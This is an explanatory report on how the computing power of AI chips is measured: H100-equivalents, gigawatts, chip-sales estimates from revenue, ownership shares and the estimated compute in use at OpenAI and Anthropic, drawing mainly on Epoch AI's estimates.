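# Computing power used by AI labs and the world supply of AI chips: how each is measured, and which one forecasts and decisions need

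## AI chips and how computing power is counted

Computing power for AI, or "compute", is the capacity of specialised processors to do arithmetic. These processors, called AI chips, AI accelerators or GPUs, multiply large tables of numbers and add up the results very fast. A modern AI model consists mostly of such tables. Training repeatedly adjusts the numbers in them until the model's output improves. Running the finished model involves converting a user's text into numbers and multiplying them by the numbers in the tables. NVIDIA, the American company that sells the most AI chips, builds its chips around "tensor cores", circuits that carry out many of these multiply-and-add steps at once.

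Training an advanced AI model takes far more computing power than one chip can supply. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *What you need to know about AI data centers* that xAI needed about 500 trillion trillion operations to train its model Grok 4. The AI circuits in a 2024 iPad Pro can do about 38 trillion operations a second, so they would take some 400,000 years to do the same training, and the iPad probably doesn't have enough memory for it. xAI used the equivalent of about 100,000 NVIDIA H100 chips. Training compute for the most advanced ("frontier") models grows about fivefold a year.

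### Operations, and operations per second

People use the word "compute" to mean either a total amount of calculation or the speed of calculation, and often switch between the two without warning. The unit of calculation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A training run is measured by the total FLOP it takes, and a chip or a building full of chips by its speed in FLOP per second. Datasheets usually write FLOP per second as "FLOPS", which is often mistaken for the plural of FLOP.

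To get from a stock of chips to a total, one has to say how long the chips run and how hard:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP per second per chip × seconds × share of the peak achieved

Training Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An H100 has a peak of 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so 100,000 of them have a peak of about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second. At that rate, the training run would take 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. No large fleet runs at its peak for a month, though. If the chips achieved 40% of their peak, a figure chosen only for illustration, the run would take 73 days.

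The number of chips a lab has tells us little about any single model. By the same arithmetic, a lab that runs a million H100s for a year at 40% of peak gets about 2.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, enough to train Grok 4 fifty times. The lab could put a large part of that into one giant model, train several models of ordinary size, or use most of it to answer customers' questions. From here on, compute means the capacity of chips, and FLOP means the total operations for a particular job.

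### The H100-equivalent

The number of chips is a poor measure of computing power because a new chip can do several times the work of an old one. The number also depends on what is counted as a chip. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that 6 million GPUs of the Blackwell generation, which followed the H100, had shipped through October 2025. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip-sales data treats this as 3 million, because each Blackwell GPU contains two pieces of silicon and Huang was counting the pieces.

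The usual remedy is to convert everything into one reference chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of chip deliveries, uses the H100 because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. The formula for a fleet in H100-equivalents (H100e) is:

H100e = number of chips × peak dense 8-bit operations per second per chip ÷ 1.979 × 10¹⁵

"8-bit" refers to the length of the numbers a chip works with. Storing each number in eight binary digits instead of sixteen makes the chip faster but less precise. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre estimates uses 8-bit because most frontier training runs now do, as far as its researchers can tell.

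The formula specifies dense performance because NVIDIA's advertised figure for the H100 assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips zeros that sit in a regular pattern. The datasheet lists 3,958 teraFLOP per second (a teraFLOP is a trillion FLOP), with the assumption in a footnote. Most frontier training runs don't use the shortcut, so the formula uses half that figure, 1,979.

NVIDIA lists its newer Rubin GPU, which is going into full production, at 17.5 petaFLOP per second in 8-bit (a petaFLOP is a thousand teraFLOP). It marks that figure as dense, so the figure doesn't need to be halved. Dividing it by the H100's 1.979 gives 8.8, so a thousand Rubins count as 8,800 H100e. For the GB300, a Blackwell product, NVIDIA gives 720 petaFLOP per second for a rack of 72 GPUs, or 10 each, but with sparsity. The dense figure is 5 each, or 2.5 H100e. Anyone who copies the GB300 figure without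 checking the footnote will credit the chip with twice its real capacity.

The conversion also works downwards. Amazon's Trainium2, a chip that Amazon designed for its own data centres, comes to about 0.66 H100e.

### What the peak leaves out

A chip reaches its peak speed only if numbers arrive from memory or other chips as fast as its tensor cores can multiply them. According to *Chip Specifications*, by the industry research firm SemiAnalysis, an H100 reads its own memory at 3,350 gigabytes per second and exchanges data with the seven other chips in its server at 450. It connects to the rest of the data centre over a 400-gigabit-per-second line, which is 50 gigabytes per second. A training run on 100,000 chips depends on all three speeds, but H100e doesn't include any of them.

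New chips don't improve evenly on these measures, as the manufacturers' specifications show:

| Chip (one GPU) | H100e (8-bit) | Same ratio in 16-bit | Memory | Memory speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1 | 1 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s |
| GB300 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 288 GB | 8 TB/s |
| Rubin | 8.8 | 4.0 | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s |

The third column matters because the number format can change how many H100s a chip is worth. The Rubin is worth nearly nine H100s in 8-bit arithmetic but only four in 16-bit. Epoch AI argues that the format rarely changes the ratio between chips, because halving the length of the numbers usually doubles the speed, and the GB300 fits that pattern. As Rubins fill data centres, part of the growth in any H100e total will come from counting in 8-bit. That growth is real if labs do train in 8-bit, but a 16-bit count would show less growth.

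For inference (running finished models), H100e probably errs the other way, understating the gain from newer chips. A Rubin counts for 3.5 times as many H100e as a GB200, an earlier Blackwell product rated at 2.53 H100e. NVIDIA projects that training a certain large model takes a quarter as many Rubins as GB200s, which is close to that ratio. But it also advertises that Rubins generate up to ten times as much text per megawatt, while H100e per megawatt rises only about threefold. NVIDIA sells these chips and chose the models for its projections, so the tenfold figure deserves some suspicion. It is still plausible that H100e understates the gain, because generating text depends heavily on memory and on even shorter number formats.

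Epoch AI describes the unit as an imperfect proxy. It is accurate enough to show that one fleet is several times the size of another, but not to show which of two fleets is larger when they differ by a fifth and use different chips.

### Gigawatts, and what they include

Companies rarely publish how many chips they have, but they are much more willing to disclose their electrical capacity. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is the only frontier lab that has directly disclosed its capacity over several years, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). It reported 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough for roughly 1.5 million average American homes. Outsiders can also estimate power from satellite photographs, because AI chips give off so much heat that the cooling equipment usually stands outdoors. Epoch AI counts the cooling units and their fans, works out how much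 heat they can remove, and infers the power of the computers inside. It thinks about 80% of these estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure.

"A gigawatt" can refer to several different measures of power, each of which includes the one before. A single H100 chip draws up to 700 watts. It sits in a server with ordinary processors, memory and fans, and its share of the server's power is 1,275 watts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Network switches and other machines between the servers add about 14%, bringing the total to 1,453 watts. This is IT power, which covers all the computing equipment. To include cooling, lighting and electrical losses, Epoch AI multiplies IT power by 1.4 for a typical site. That gives about 2,030 watts of facility power per H100, nearly three times the chip's own 700 watts.

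The 1.4 is a peak power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the facility's maximum power divided by the maximum IT power. Ordinary PUE is an average over time and is lower, because cooling uses the most power on hot days. Google reports an average PUE of 1.09 for 2025. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest operators.

Converting gigawatts back to H100e requires knowing or guessing which chips are in the building. The table is based on one gigawatt of IT power, all used by a single type of chip.

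| Chip | IT watts per chip | Chips in 1 GW | H100e in 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,453 | 688,000 | 0.7 million |
| GB200 | 2,090 | 478,000 | 1.2 million |
| Rubin | about 2,500 | 400,000 | 3.5 million |

The Rubin row uses NVIDIA's figure of 40,000 GPUs in a 100-megawatt site and assumes the 100 megawatts is all IT power. If it includes cooling, the true number is even higher. Either way, a lab that doubles its gigawatts while replacing old chips with new ones far more than doubles its compute, and comparing two labs by gigawatts alone overstates the relative compute of the one with older chips.

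Misreading the type of power causes a smaller error than misjudging the chips, but not a trivial one. A gigawatt of GB200s is 1.2 million H100e if the figure means IT power and about 860,000 if it means power for the whole facility at a PUE of 1.4. The power totals in Epoch AI's chip sales data cover only the chips, which account for about half the power their data centres need.

### Who makes, who owns, who uses

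Three kinds of company handle an AI chip. The chip maker designs and sells it. NVIDIA is the main chip maker, followed by Google (which develops its TPU chips with Broadcom), Amazon, AMD and the Chinese firms Huawei and Cambricon. The data-centre owner buys the chip, installs it and supplies the power. Most of the world's AI chips belong to the largest owners, called hyperscalers: Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and, by some definitions, Oracle. The lab uses the chip to develop AI models. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) follows five American labs: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI).

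A chip can appear under one company in a table of owners and under another in a table of users, so adding the two tables would count it twice. In a simple case, NVIDIA sells chips to Oracle, which rents them to OpenAI. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists such chips under Oracle, though Oracle may never train a model on them. Many cases are more complicated. Google designs chips, owns data centres and has its own AI lab, but it also rents chips to Anthropic, which competes directly with that lab. SpaceX owns the data centres that SpaceXAI uses, and in 2026 it began renting part of them to Anthropic.

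An AI lab uses its chips for experiments, training and inference. Experiments are mostly smaller training runs that test an idea before the lab tries it at full scale. Training produces the model that the lab will release, and inference runs the finished model for customers or the lab's own staff. R&D compute includes experiments, training and internal inference. The same chips can generally do all of this work, so a lab can shift capacity from customers to research, but it loses sales when it does.

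### Five answers to one question

The question "How much compute is there?" has at least five reasonable answers. The figures below are rough estimates for the end of 2025 from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

- Sold: all the AI chips that makers have delivered worldwide, about 20 million H100e.
- Running: the chips already installed and working, perhaps 12 to 16 million H100e, since installation takes time.
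- Owned: the chips that belong to one company, whoever uses them; for Google, about 5 million H100e.
- In use: the chips available to one lab, busy or idle, rented or not; for OpenAI, about 1.7 million H100e.
- Could use: the most that a lab could have running by a stated date, given its money, contracts and suppliers.

The top figure in the list is nearly twelve times OpenAI's. A forecaster who wants to know how quickly OpenAI's models might improve and an official who wants to know whether export rules are holding back a rival country could both ask for "the amount of compute" and be given the same figure, 20 million. Some researchers argue that a lab's own compute is usually the figure that matters. Which of the five figures should each of them ask for, and how far can anyone outside the companies trust it?

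## The world's stock of AI chips and who owns it

The largest of the five figures, about 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, comes mostly from chip makers' financial reports. Few makers disclose how many AI chips they sell, but listed companies have to disclose revenue, so Epoch AI estimates the number of chips from NVIDIA, AMD and Google (TPUs) by dividing revenue by price. It relies mainly on company statements and outside analysts for Amazon and Huawei.

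### From NVIDIA's revenue to a number of chips

For each type of chip, the calculation is:

chips sold = compute revenue × share from hardware × this chip's share of sales ÷ average price

For example, in NVIDIA's 2025 fiscal year, which ran from about February 2024 to January 2025, the company's data-centre division took in $115.3 billion. NVIDIA classes $102.3 billion of that as "compute" and the rest as networking, which Epoch AI leaves out. The compute figure includes some software and cloud rental, so Epoch AI assumes 95 to 99% of it came from hardware. At 97%, hardware revenue would be $99.2 billion.

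The next step is the product mix. NVIDIA doesn't regularly publish sales by chip, but its executives say a good deal about them when they present quarterly results. The H20, a heavily slowed-down chip for the Chinese market, brought in about 13% of revenue. Blackwell chips started shipping late in the year and earned $11 billion in the final quarter. Nearly all the rest came from the Hopper generation, meaning the H100 and the H200, a version with more memory. Dividing each amount by the middle of Epoch AI's price range gives the following:

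| Chip | Revenue | Average price | Chips | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | $75.3 billion | $28,200 | 2.67 million | 1 | 2.67 million |
| H20 | $12.9 billion | $12,200 | 1.06 million | 0.15 | 0.16 million |
| Blackwell | $11.0 billion | $37,200 | 0.30 million | 2.53 | 0.75 million |
| All | $99.2 billion | | 4.0 million | | 3.6 million |

H20s made up about a quarter of the chips but only 4% of the computing power, so a wrong guess about the mix of chips can cause a larger error in estimated computing power than a wrong guess about total revenue.

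Epoch AI's own model repeats the calculation many times with uncertain inputs drawn at random from their ranges, and reports the median result. For the third quarter of 2024 alone, it estimates 791,000 Hoppers, with a 90% range of 676,000 to 930,000. This is one of its narrower ranges; for most chips, the top is about twice the bottom.

Price causes much of the uncertainty. In 2024, CNBC reported that analysts put the H100 at $25,000 to $40,000, while SemiAnalysis told the Financial Times that NVIDIA was selling it for $20,000 to $23,000. Some of the higher figures probably include part of the price of the server around the chip. An average price of $25,000 would put the table's Hopper count at 3.0 million, and $32,000 would put it at 2.4 million.

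Jensen Huang's public statements provide a check on Epoch AI's model. He said that NVIDIA had shipped 4 million Hoppers outside China through October 2025, and his Blackwell figure comes to 3 million GPUs by the usual count. The model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million, respectively. The Hopper match is weak evidence because the model was adjusted to produce fewer Hoppers. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, its researchers fixed a code error, found that the corrected model produced more Hoppers than NVIDIA had apparently disclosed, and raised their price assumptions to compensate. The Blackwell estimate, which is 15% low, is a fairer test. If Huang's numbers are right on both, the model undercounts the total by about 0.8 million H100e, which is tolerable in a stock of 20 million.

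### The other chip makers

Google buys its TPUs from Broadcom, which reported about $20 billion of AI chip revenue in 2025 and said that custom processors made up roughly 65% of it. Epoch AI attributes about 90% of the custom-processor revenue, or some $12 billion, to Google. Nobody publishes TPU prices, so Epoch AI estimates them by adding up the cost of the silicon, memory, packaging and assembly and assuming that Broadcom keeps a gross margin of around 60%. At that margin, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500. This method gives a price of about $12,000 for the v7, the newest TPU in the 2025 data. Outside estimates range from $8,000 to $13,000.

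The mix of TPU generations is harder to estimate than NVIDIA's chip mix because Google says little about it. In January 2026, Epoch AI revised its assumptions about Broadcom's margins and about when production had moved from one TPU generation to the next. These changes raised its estimate of the number of TPUs by 5% and its estimate of their computing power by 36%.

Epoch AI's estimate for Amazon turned out worse. It first estimated that Amazon had about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, based on the size of two large campuses and a guess at how much of Amazon's fleet they held. In February 2026, Amazon announced that 1.4 million had "landed", and Epoch AI adopted that number. The correction removed roughly 0.7 million H100e, which was less than 4% of the world total but nearly half of the Trainium2 estimate. A mistake about one maker can therefore make the figure for that company's chips badly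 wrong while changing the world total fairly little.

Drawing on analysts' figures, Epoch AI estimates about 800,000 Huawei chips in 2025, or 530,000 H100e. The US Commerce Department put the figure at 200,000 chips, possibly because it counted only those made entirely within China. Cambricon, a smaller Chinese firm, publishes its unit sales, which imply about 110,000 of its main AI chip in 2025, or 29,000 H100e.

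The total leaves out chips designed by Meta, Microsoft, Intel, and start-ups such as Cerebras, which Epoch AI thinks add up to less than 10% of the world's AI compute. It also includes chips that owners have since scrapped. Neither matters much yet, because recent sales are so large compared with earlier ones.

### Twenty million, and what came after

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total at more than 15 million H100e. Much of the gap between that and the later figure of 20 million probably comes from chips delivered after October 2025, when the NVIDIA data behind the first figure ended. For the last quarter of 2025, Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* lists 2.96 million H100e from NVIDIA, 976,000 from Google, 226,000 from AMD, 221,000 from Amazon and 132,000 from Huawei. These add up to about 4.5 million, more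 than a fifth of all the AI compute sold to date.

Epoch AI finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. If sales kept growing at that pace after the fourth quarter of 2025, makers delivered another 22 million H100e in the first nine months of 2026, and the total passed 40 million by the end of September.

Growth is uneven from quarter to quarter. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs (2 million H100e) in the third quarter of 2026, twice the computing power of the quarter before. NVIDIA had not yet recorded any sales of Rubin, its newest generation, by the end of July. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth is slowing, but they aren't statistically significant and could reflect the wait for Rubin.

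### Sold but not yet running

A chip maker records a sale when it delivers the hardware to its immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers. Someone still has to build the server, ship it, install it and connect it to power and cooling. The time from recorded sale to first use is called the deployment lag.

Epoch AI handles it by looking back. If chips take one quarter to install, the stock running at the end of 2025 equals the stock sold by the end of September, about 16 million H100e. If they take two quarters, it equals the stock sold by the end of June, about 12 million. Such a short delay makes such a large difference because of growth. When the stock grows by a factor of g each year and every chip waits L years, then:

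share of the stock running = 1 ÷ g^L

Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025. With g = 3, 76% of the stock is running if the lag is one quarter and 58% if it is two quarters, close to the figures above. In an industry growing 20% a year, more than 95% would be running with a one-quarter lag, and few people would correct for the difference.

There is little direct evidence on the lag. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that it took about three months after delivery to start earning money from the hardware. By late 2025 it had cut this to "within weeks". That favours 16 million over 12 million, but CoreWeave is only one company, and it counts from delivery, while NVIDIA may have booked the sale well before then.

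A new generation of chips can also delay installations across the industry at once. In early 2025, overheating in the racks delayed many installations of NVIDIA's GB200 by months, even after cloud companies had received the servers. An unusually small share of the stock was running in the first half of that year, and an estimate based on the lag measured at CoreWeave in a good quarter would have been too high.

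Even a correct typical lag gives the wrong count of running chips if some chips wait much longer than others. In an extreme example from Epoch AI, two thirds of chips sit in storage for a year and owners install the rest at once. If the stock triples from 6.7 million to 20 million H100e in a year, the running stock is the original 6.7 million plus a third of the 13.3 million sold since, or 11.1 million. Applying the typical chip's one-year wait to every chip would give only 6.7 million. Using the average wait of eight months gives 9.6 million, which is still too low. Under fast growth the most recent sales are the largest, so the chips installed quickly add more to the running stock than the slow ones take away.

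The lag can only get so long, because companies that can't install their chips will eventually stop buying more. A year of healthy sales therefore suggests that there was no severe blockage shortly before. But the limit is loose, because a buyer who fears a shortage may stockpile chips for a while. When Epoch AI estimates the compute of particular companies, it allows for a lag of half a quarter to two quarters. For Google, which owns about 5 million H100e, this gives an estimate of 3.4 million running, with a 90% range of 2.6 to 4.6 million.

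### Dividing the chips among their owners

Epoch AI estimates who owns the stock by assigning each chip's sales to buyers. Custom chips are easy to assign, at least through 2025, with all TPUs going to Google and all Trainiums to Amazon. This shortcut stops working in 2026, when Broadcom begins selling TPUs to other companies, including Anthropic.

NVIDIA has many more customers and doesn't publish a list of who bought what. It has said repeatedly that the largest cloud companies account for around half of its data-centre revenue, and analysts at Bloomberg and the research firm Omdia have estimated the shares of individual companies. Epoch AI averages these estimates for 2024 and then adjusts them for 2025 so that they agree with NVIDIA's statements and with what each company spent on buildings and equipment:

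| Company | Share of NVIDIA's data-centre revenue, 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 21% | 21% |
| Meta | 11% | about 13% |
| Amazon | 8% | about 9% |
| Google | 8% | about 9% |
| Oracle | about 5% | 7–8% |

For example, Epoch AI adjusted Meta's share upward from 11%. At 11%, NVIDIA chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's investment in 2025, which Epoch AI thought unlikely because the company was investing heavily in AI. Meta's own plans slightly support the higher share. In January 2024, Meta said it would buy 340,000 Hoppers that year, which would have been about 12.5% of those sold, but it never confirmed that it did. Oracle's figure is the least certain in the table because few analysts had covered its purchases.

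Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owned around 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, about a quarter of the world total and far more than any other company. Almost 4 million of that is TPUs (range 3.1 to 4.5 million), so Google's lead depends on the TPU estimates and on how well peak 8-bit speed represents what a TPU can do. Google would probably still lead even if there were a fairly large error in either. Microsoft, the biggest buyer of NVIDIA chips, had a fifth of the roughly 13 million H100e that NVIDIA had sold, or less than 3 million.

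Epoch AI estimates that Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The shares in the table rest partly on judgement, so the method is only precise enough to support "roughly 70%".

The remaining owners include SpaceX, smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, businesses that want their own machines, national laboratories and Chinese companies. NVIDIA also reports that around 15% of its AI sales in 2025 were for "sovereign AI", meaning projects supported by governments outside the US. Private companies seem to own most of these projects, so this category overlaps with the others.

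### China's share

Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the stock at the end of 2025, or a little more than 1 million H100e. Huawei's chips from 2024 and 2025 account for about 710,000 of that. Most of the rest are NVIDIA chips, either slower versions that NVIDIA was allowed to sell in China or chips bought before the first American export controls.

China's 5% share excludes smuggled chips. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought more than 100,000 NVIDIA A100s and H100s into China in 2024. Even if all of them were H100s, 100,000 chips would add only half a percentage point to China's share of the 2025 stock. A later study by Epoch AI estimated somewhat more smuggling than earlier work, but well within the earlier error ranges. China would need millions of smuggled chips to come close to the American hyperscalers.

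A second omission is harder to estimate. Chinese companies can rent chips in data centres outside China, which American rules generally allow, and Epoch AI counts those chips under the data centre's owner.

Counting chips by location gives different shares. Using customs records and data on domestic production, Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the US and about 10% in China. The 10% figure is newer than the 5% figure, covers a longer period, and measures where chips went regardless of who owns them, so both may be correct.

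### Why ownership doesn't reveal use

The ownership estimates help show how concentrated control of the hardware is and how that changes over time. Company rankings may be more certain than the error ranges suggest. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that two companies' ranges can overlap only because NVIDIA's total chip sales are uncertain, and an error in that total shifts both companies' estimates in the same direction.

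Ownership figures are a poor guide to who uses the chips, however, because rented chips count under the cloud company that owns them. Google's 5 million H100e serve its search and advertising systems and its cloud customers as well as its AI lab. Microsoft rents chips from smaller clouds and rents them out again, so some of the chips its customers use aren't counted under Microsoft. Meta owns more compute than OpenAI uses and has signed contracts to rent additional compute.

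The error is greatest for OpenAI and Anthropic, the two labs that forecasters ask about most. They own almost none of the chips they use, so an estimate of their compute has to start from other evidence, mainly how much electricity their data centres can draw and what they pay cloud companies.

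## Compute in use at labs that rent their chips: OpenAI and Anthropic

Compute in use covers every chip available to a lab, so if a lab rents 100,000 chips and 20,000 of them are idle one night, all 100,000 count. Epoch AI uses this definition and doesn't estimate how heavily the chips are used. Some idle time is normal. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's chief financial officer wrote that capacity sometimes runs ahead of usage and sometimes falls behind it (Friar, 2026). Counting idle chips suits the available evidence, because a lab pays rent and needs a power connection for its chips whether or not they are running.

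### Models that run on another company's cloud

The definition is harder to apply when another company sells access to a lab's models. A business can buy access to OpenAI's models from OpenAI or from Microsoft, which runs them on its own cloud. OpenAI used to earn a share of Microsoft's sales, but it probably can't take chips away from Microsoft's customers to train its next model. On a strict reading of "available to the lab", those chips aren't part of OpenAI's compute in use. The same doubt applies to the chips that run Anthropic's Claude models when Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to them.

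The two labs account for these sales in opposite ways. Before 2026, OpenAI didn't pay for the chips that Microsoft used and booked only its 20% share of the revenue. Since a renegotiation in April 2026, it has received no share. Anthropic books everything the customer pays as revenue, pays for the chips, and gives the cloud company a cut. Anthropic's IPO prospectus lists this cut under sales and marketing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Anthropic's compute costs therefore include the chips used for third-party sales, while OpenAI's don't. Epoch AI follows each company's accounting and thinks this choice changes the estimates by around 10 to 25%.

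Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's sales through its cloud partners from the fees Anthropic paid them. These fees were reportedly $360 million in 2025, or 8% of Anthropic's revenue, and made up about half the gross margin (the revenue left after the cost of serving customers) on those sales. If that margin was between 40% and 80%, the partners kept 20 to 40% of the sales, so the sales came to between $0.9 billion and $1.8 billion. Epoch AI's estimate is roughly $1 billion, which is 20 to 25% of Anthropic's revenue. Most of Anthropic's compute went to research and training, so the chips used to serve these sales were only about a tenth of its total. That share could be higher, because Anthropic had only 12% of its revenue left after serving costs in the first half of 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. With thinner margins, the partners would have had to sell more to earn the same $360 million.

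The high estimate for OpenAI is that Microsoft's chips for this purpose equalled about 25% of OpenAI's own fleet. A few months earlier, Epoch AI's likely figure was 25% and its upper bound was 50%.

Counting third-party chips the same way for both labs increases OpenAI's estimated lead. Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 are 1.74 million H100e for OpenAI and 1.19 million for Anthropic, a ratio of about 1.5, but only Anthropic's figure includes third-party chips. Removing them takes a tenth off Anthropic's figure and raises the ratio to 1.6. Including them for both labs instead adds 25% to OpenAI's figure and raises the ratio to 1.8. An estimate of how fast a lab can do research should exclude third-party chips, because the lab can't easily move them to experiments. They belong in an estimate of how much hardware the world devotes to running a lab's models.

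### From gigawatts to chips at OpenAI

Friar gave OpenAI's capacity as 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. Epoch AI takes these as year-end figures.

Friar didn't specify whether the figures refer to IT power or to the power of the whole facility. Epoch AI thinks there is a 90% chance that they refer to IT power, partly because the tech industry usually quotes it. Reading them as facility power would also give OpenAI just over 1 million H100e at the end of 2025, which is low for what it was spending. The two kinds of power can differ substantially. A campus that the data-centre developer Hut 8 is building for Anthropic in Louisiana will draw 330 megawatts to deliver 245 megawatts of usable compute, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. If OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts were facility power and its sites had the same ratio, its IT power would be 1.4 gigawatts.

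The next step is to estimate the mix of chips. OpenAI relied mainly on NVIDIA chips through 2025 and reportedly rented most of them on multi-year contracts, so most chips it added in 2023 were still in its fleet two years later. Epoch AI assumes that each year's additions matched the mix NVIDIA was selling at the time, after allowing for the deployment lag. Suppose NVIDIA sold a million H100s needing 1,500 watts each and a million A100s, an older chip, needing 1,000 watts each in one year. The H100s would account for 60% of the power, so if OpenAI added 100 megawatts that year, the method would assign 60 to H100s and 40 to A100s.

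By the end of 2025, this gives OpenAI about 1.48 Hopper chips for every Blackwell. Using the wattages from the first section, one can then do the conversion by hand:

power of 1.48 Hoppers and 1 Blackwell = 1.48 × 1,453 + 2,090 = 4,240 watts

computing power of the same chips = 1.48 × 1 + 1 × 2.53 = 4.01 H100e

That is about 945 H100e per megawatt, so 1,900 megawatts would be 1.80 million H100e. Epoch AI's full model also includes the remaining A100s and draws its uncertain inputs at random many times. Its median estimate is 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

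Rounding in OpenAI's disclosure adds little to that interval, since 50 megawatts is less than 3% of 1,900. The 14% that Epoch AI adds for equipment outside the servers contributes much more, because its estimate of that figure ranges from 0% to 35%. At 35%, the same number of megawatts would support 16% fewer chips than at 14%. A longer deployment lag also lowers the estimate, because OpenAI would have had fewer Blackwells and more Hoppers by the end of the year. The one-in-ten chance that Friar meant facility power lowers the bottom of the interval further.

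The same method gives a series for three years, which Epoch AI published in September 2026:

| End of year | Disclosed power | Estimated H100e | H100e per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 | 515 |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 | 643 |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1,743,000 | 917 |

OpenAI's electrical capacity grew 9.5-fold over the two years, while its estimated computing power grew about 17-fold because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt, as the last column shows. The first row is the least reliable, because a rounded 0.2 could mean anything from 0.15 to 0.25 gigawatts. Because of rounding alone, the 17-fold figure could easily be 14 or 22.

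### From dollars to chips at Anthropic

Epoch AI had no power figure for Anthropic at the end of 2024, so it used what the lab paid for cloud computing:

H100e = yearly spending rate ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760)

There are 8,760 hours in a year.

The spending rate has to be the rate on the last day of the year, and companies report totals for the whole year. The news site The Information reported that Anthropic spent $2.5 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. A lab that spends 2.7 times as much each year is spending much faster in December than it was in January. If spending rises smoothly by a factor of g each year, then:

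rate at year end = that year's total × ln g ÷ (1 − 1/g)

With g = 2.7, the multiplier is about 1.58, which puts Anthropic's spending at $3.9 billion a year by the end of 2024. Epoch AI's median estimate is lower, at $3.58 billion, because it thinks more of the growth probably came late in 2025.

The price is harder to estimate. One-year rentals of an H100 fell from about $3 an hour in 2023 to a little over $2 in 2024. Anthropic probably paid less than that, because it signs long contracts and uses many of Amazon's and Google's cheaper chips, but its bill may include items other than chip time, which would raise the apparent hourly price. Epoch AI uses $1.95 an hour, or $17,082 a year, and at that price $3.58 billion would rent about 209,000 H100e. The 90% interval is 145,000 to 298,000. Much of that range comes from uncertainty about the price, since $1.50 an hour would give 272,000 and $2.50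 would give 163,000.

Anthropic's prospectus has since provided better spending data. According to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*, the company spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, about three times as much as in 2024. That implies about $2.4 billion for 2024, very close to The Information's number. The new figure makes little difference to the estimate, which is more sensitive to price than to spending.

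### Do the two methods agree?

OpenAI is the best place to compare them, because it has both disclosed its power and reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Epoch AI ran both models. (The power medians can differ slightly from those in the table above because the model uses random draws.)

| End of year | Power method | 90% interval | Spending method | 90% interval |
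|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 384,000 | 276,000–485,000 | 506,000 | 297,000–773,000 |
| 2025 | 1.74 million | 1.24–2.17 million | 1.64 million | 1.14–2.41 million |

The power and spending estimates for 2025 differ by only 6%. This is decent evidence that Friar was quoting IT power, since the power estimate would be well below the spending estimate if the figure were for facility power. The evidence is not conclusive, because the interval for the spending estimate extends down to 1.14 million.

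For 2024, the spending method gives an estimate about a third higher than the power method does, which old contracts may explain. The smooth-growth formula puts OpenAI's spending at around $10 billion a year at the end of 2024, or about $3 an hour for each of 384,000 H100e. That was too high for an H100 in late 2024 but normal for one rented in 2023. If OpenAI was still paying 2023 prices on part of its fleet, a calculation using 2024 prices would overestimate its number of chips. OpenAI's true power could also have been nearer 0.65 gigawatts than 0.6, which would raise the power-based estimate and close some of the gap.

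Epoch AI relies on the power method for OpenAI because OpenAI disclosed its capacity directly, while the spending method needs assumptions about price and timing. The spending method is most useful as a check on the power estimate, or when there is no power figure.

NVIDIA also says in its annual report that one "AI research and deployment company", which is how OpenAI describes itself, accounted for a "meaningful amount" of NVIDIA's revenue by buying cloud services from NVIDIA's customers. Companies often single out a customer once it reaches 10% of revenue, though NVIDIA didn't say this one had. OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e would be about 13% of all the computing power NVIDIA had sold by the end of 2025, which is at least consistent with "meaningful amount".

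### Anthropic at the end of 2025

Epoch AI's power figure for Anthropic at this date comes from OpenAI. In April 2026, OpenAI sent its investors a memo comparing its own 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 with an estimated 1.4 for Anthropic, according to Kim in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. Both companies were preparing to list on the stock market (Quartz, 2026), and OpenAI was arguing that its rival was short of compute, so it had an obvious reason to choose a low number for Anthropic. Anthropic's prospectus can't be used to check the estimate because it gives no capacity in gigawatts.

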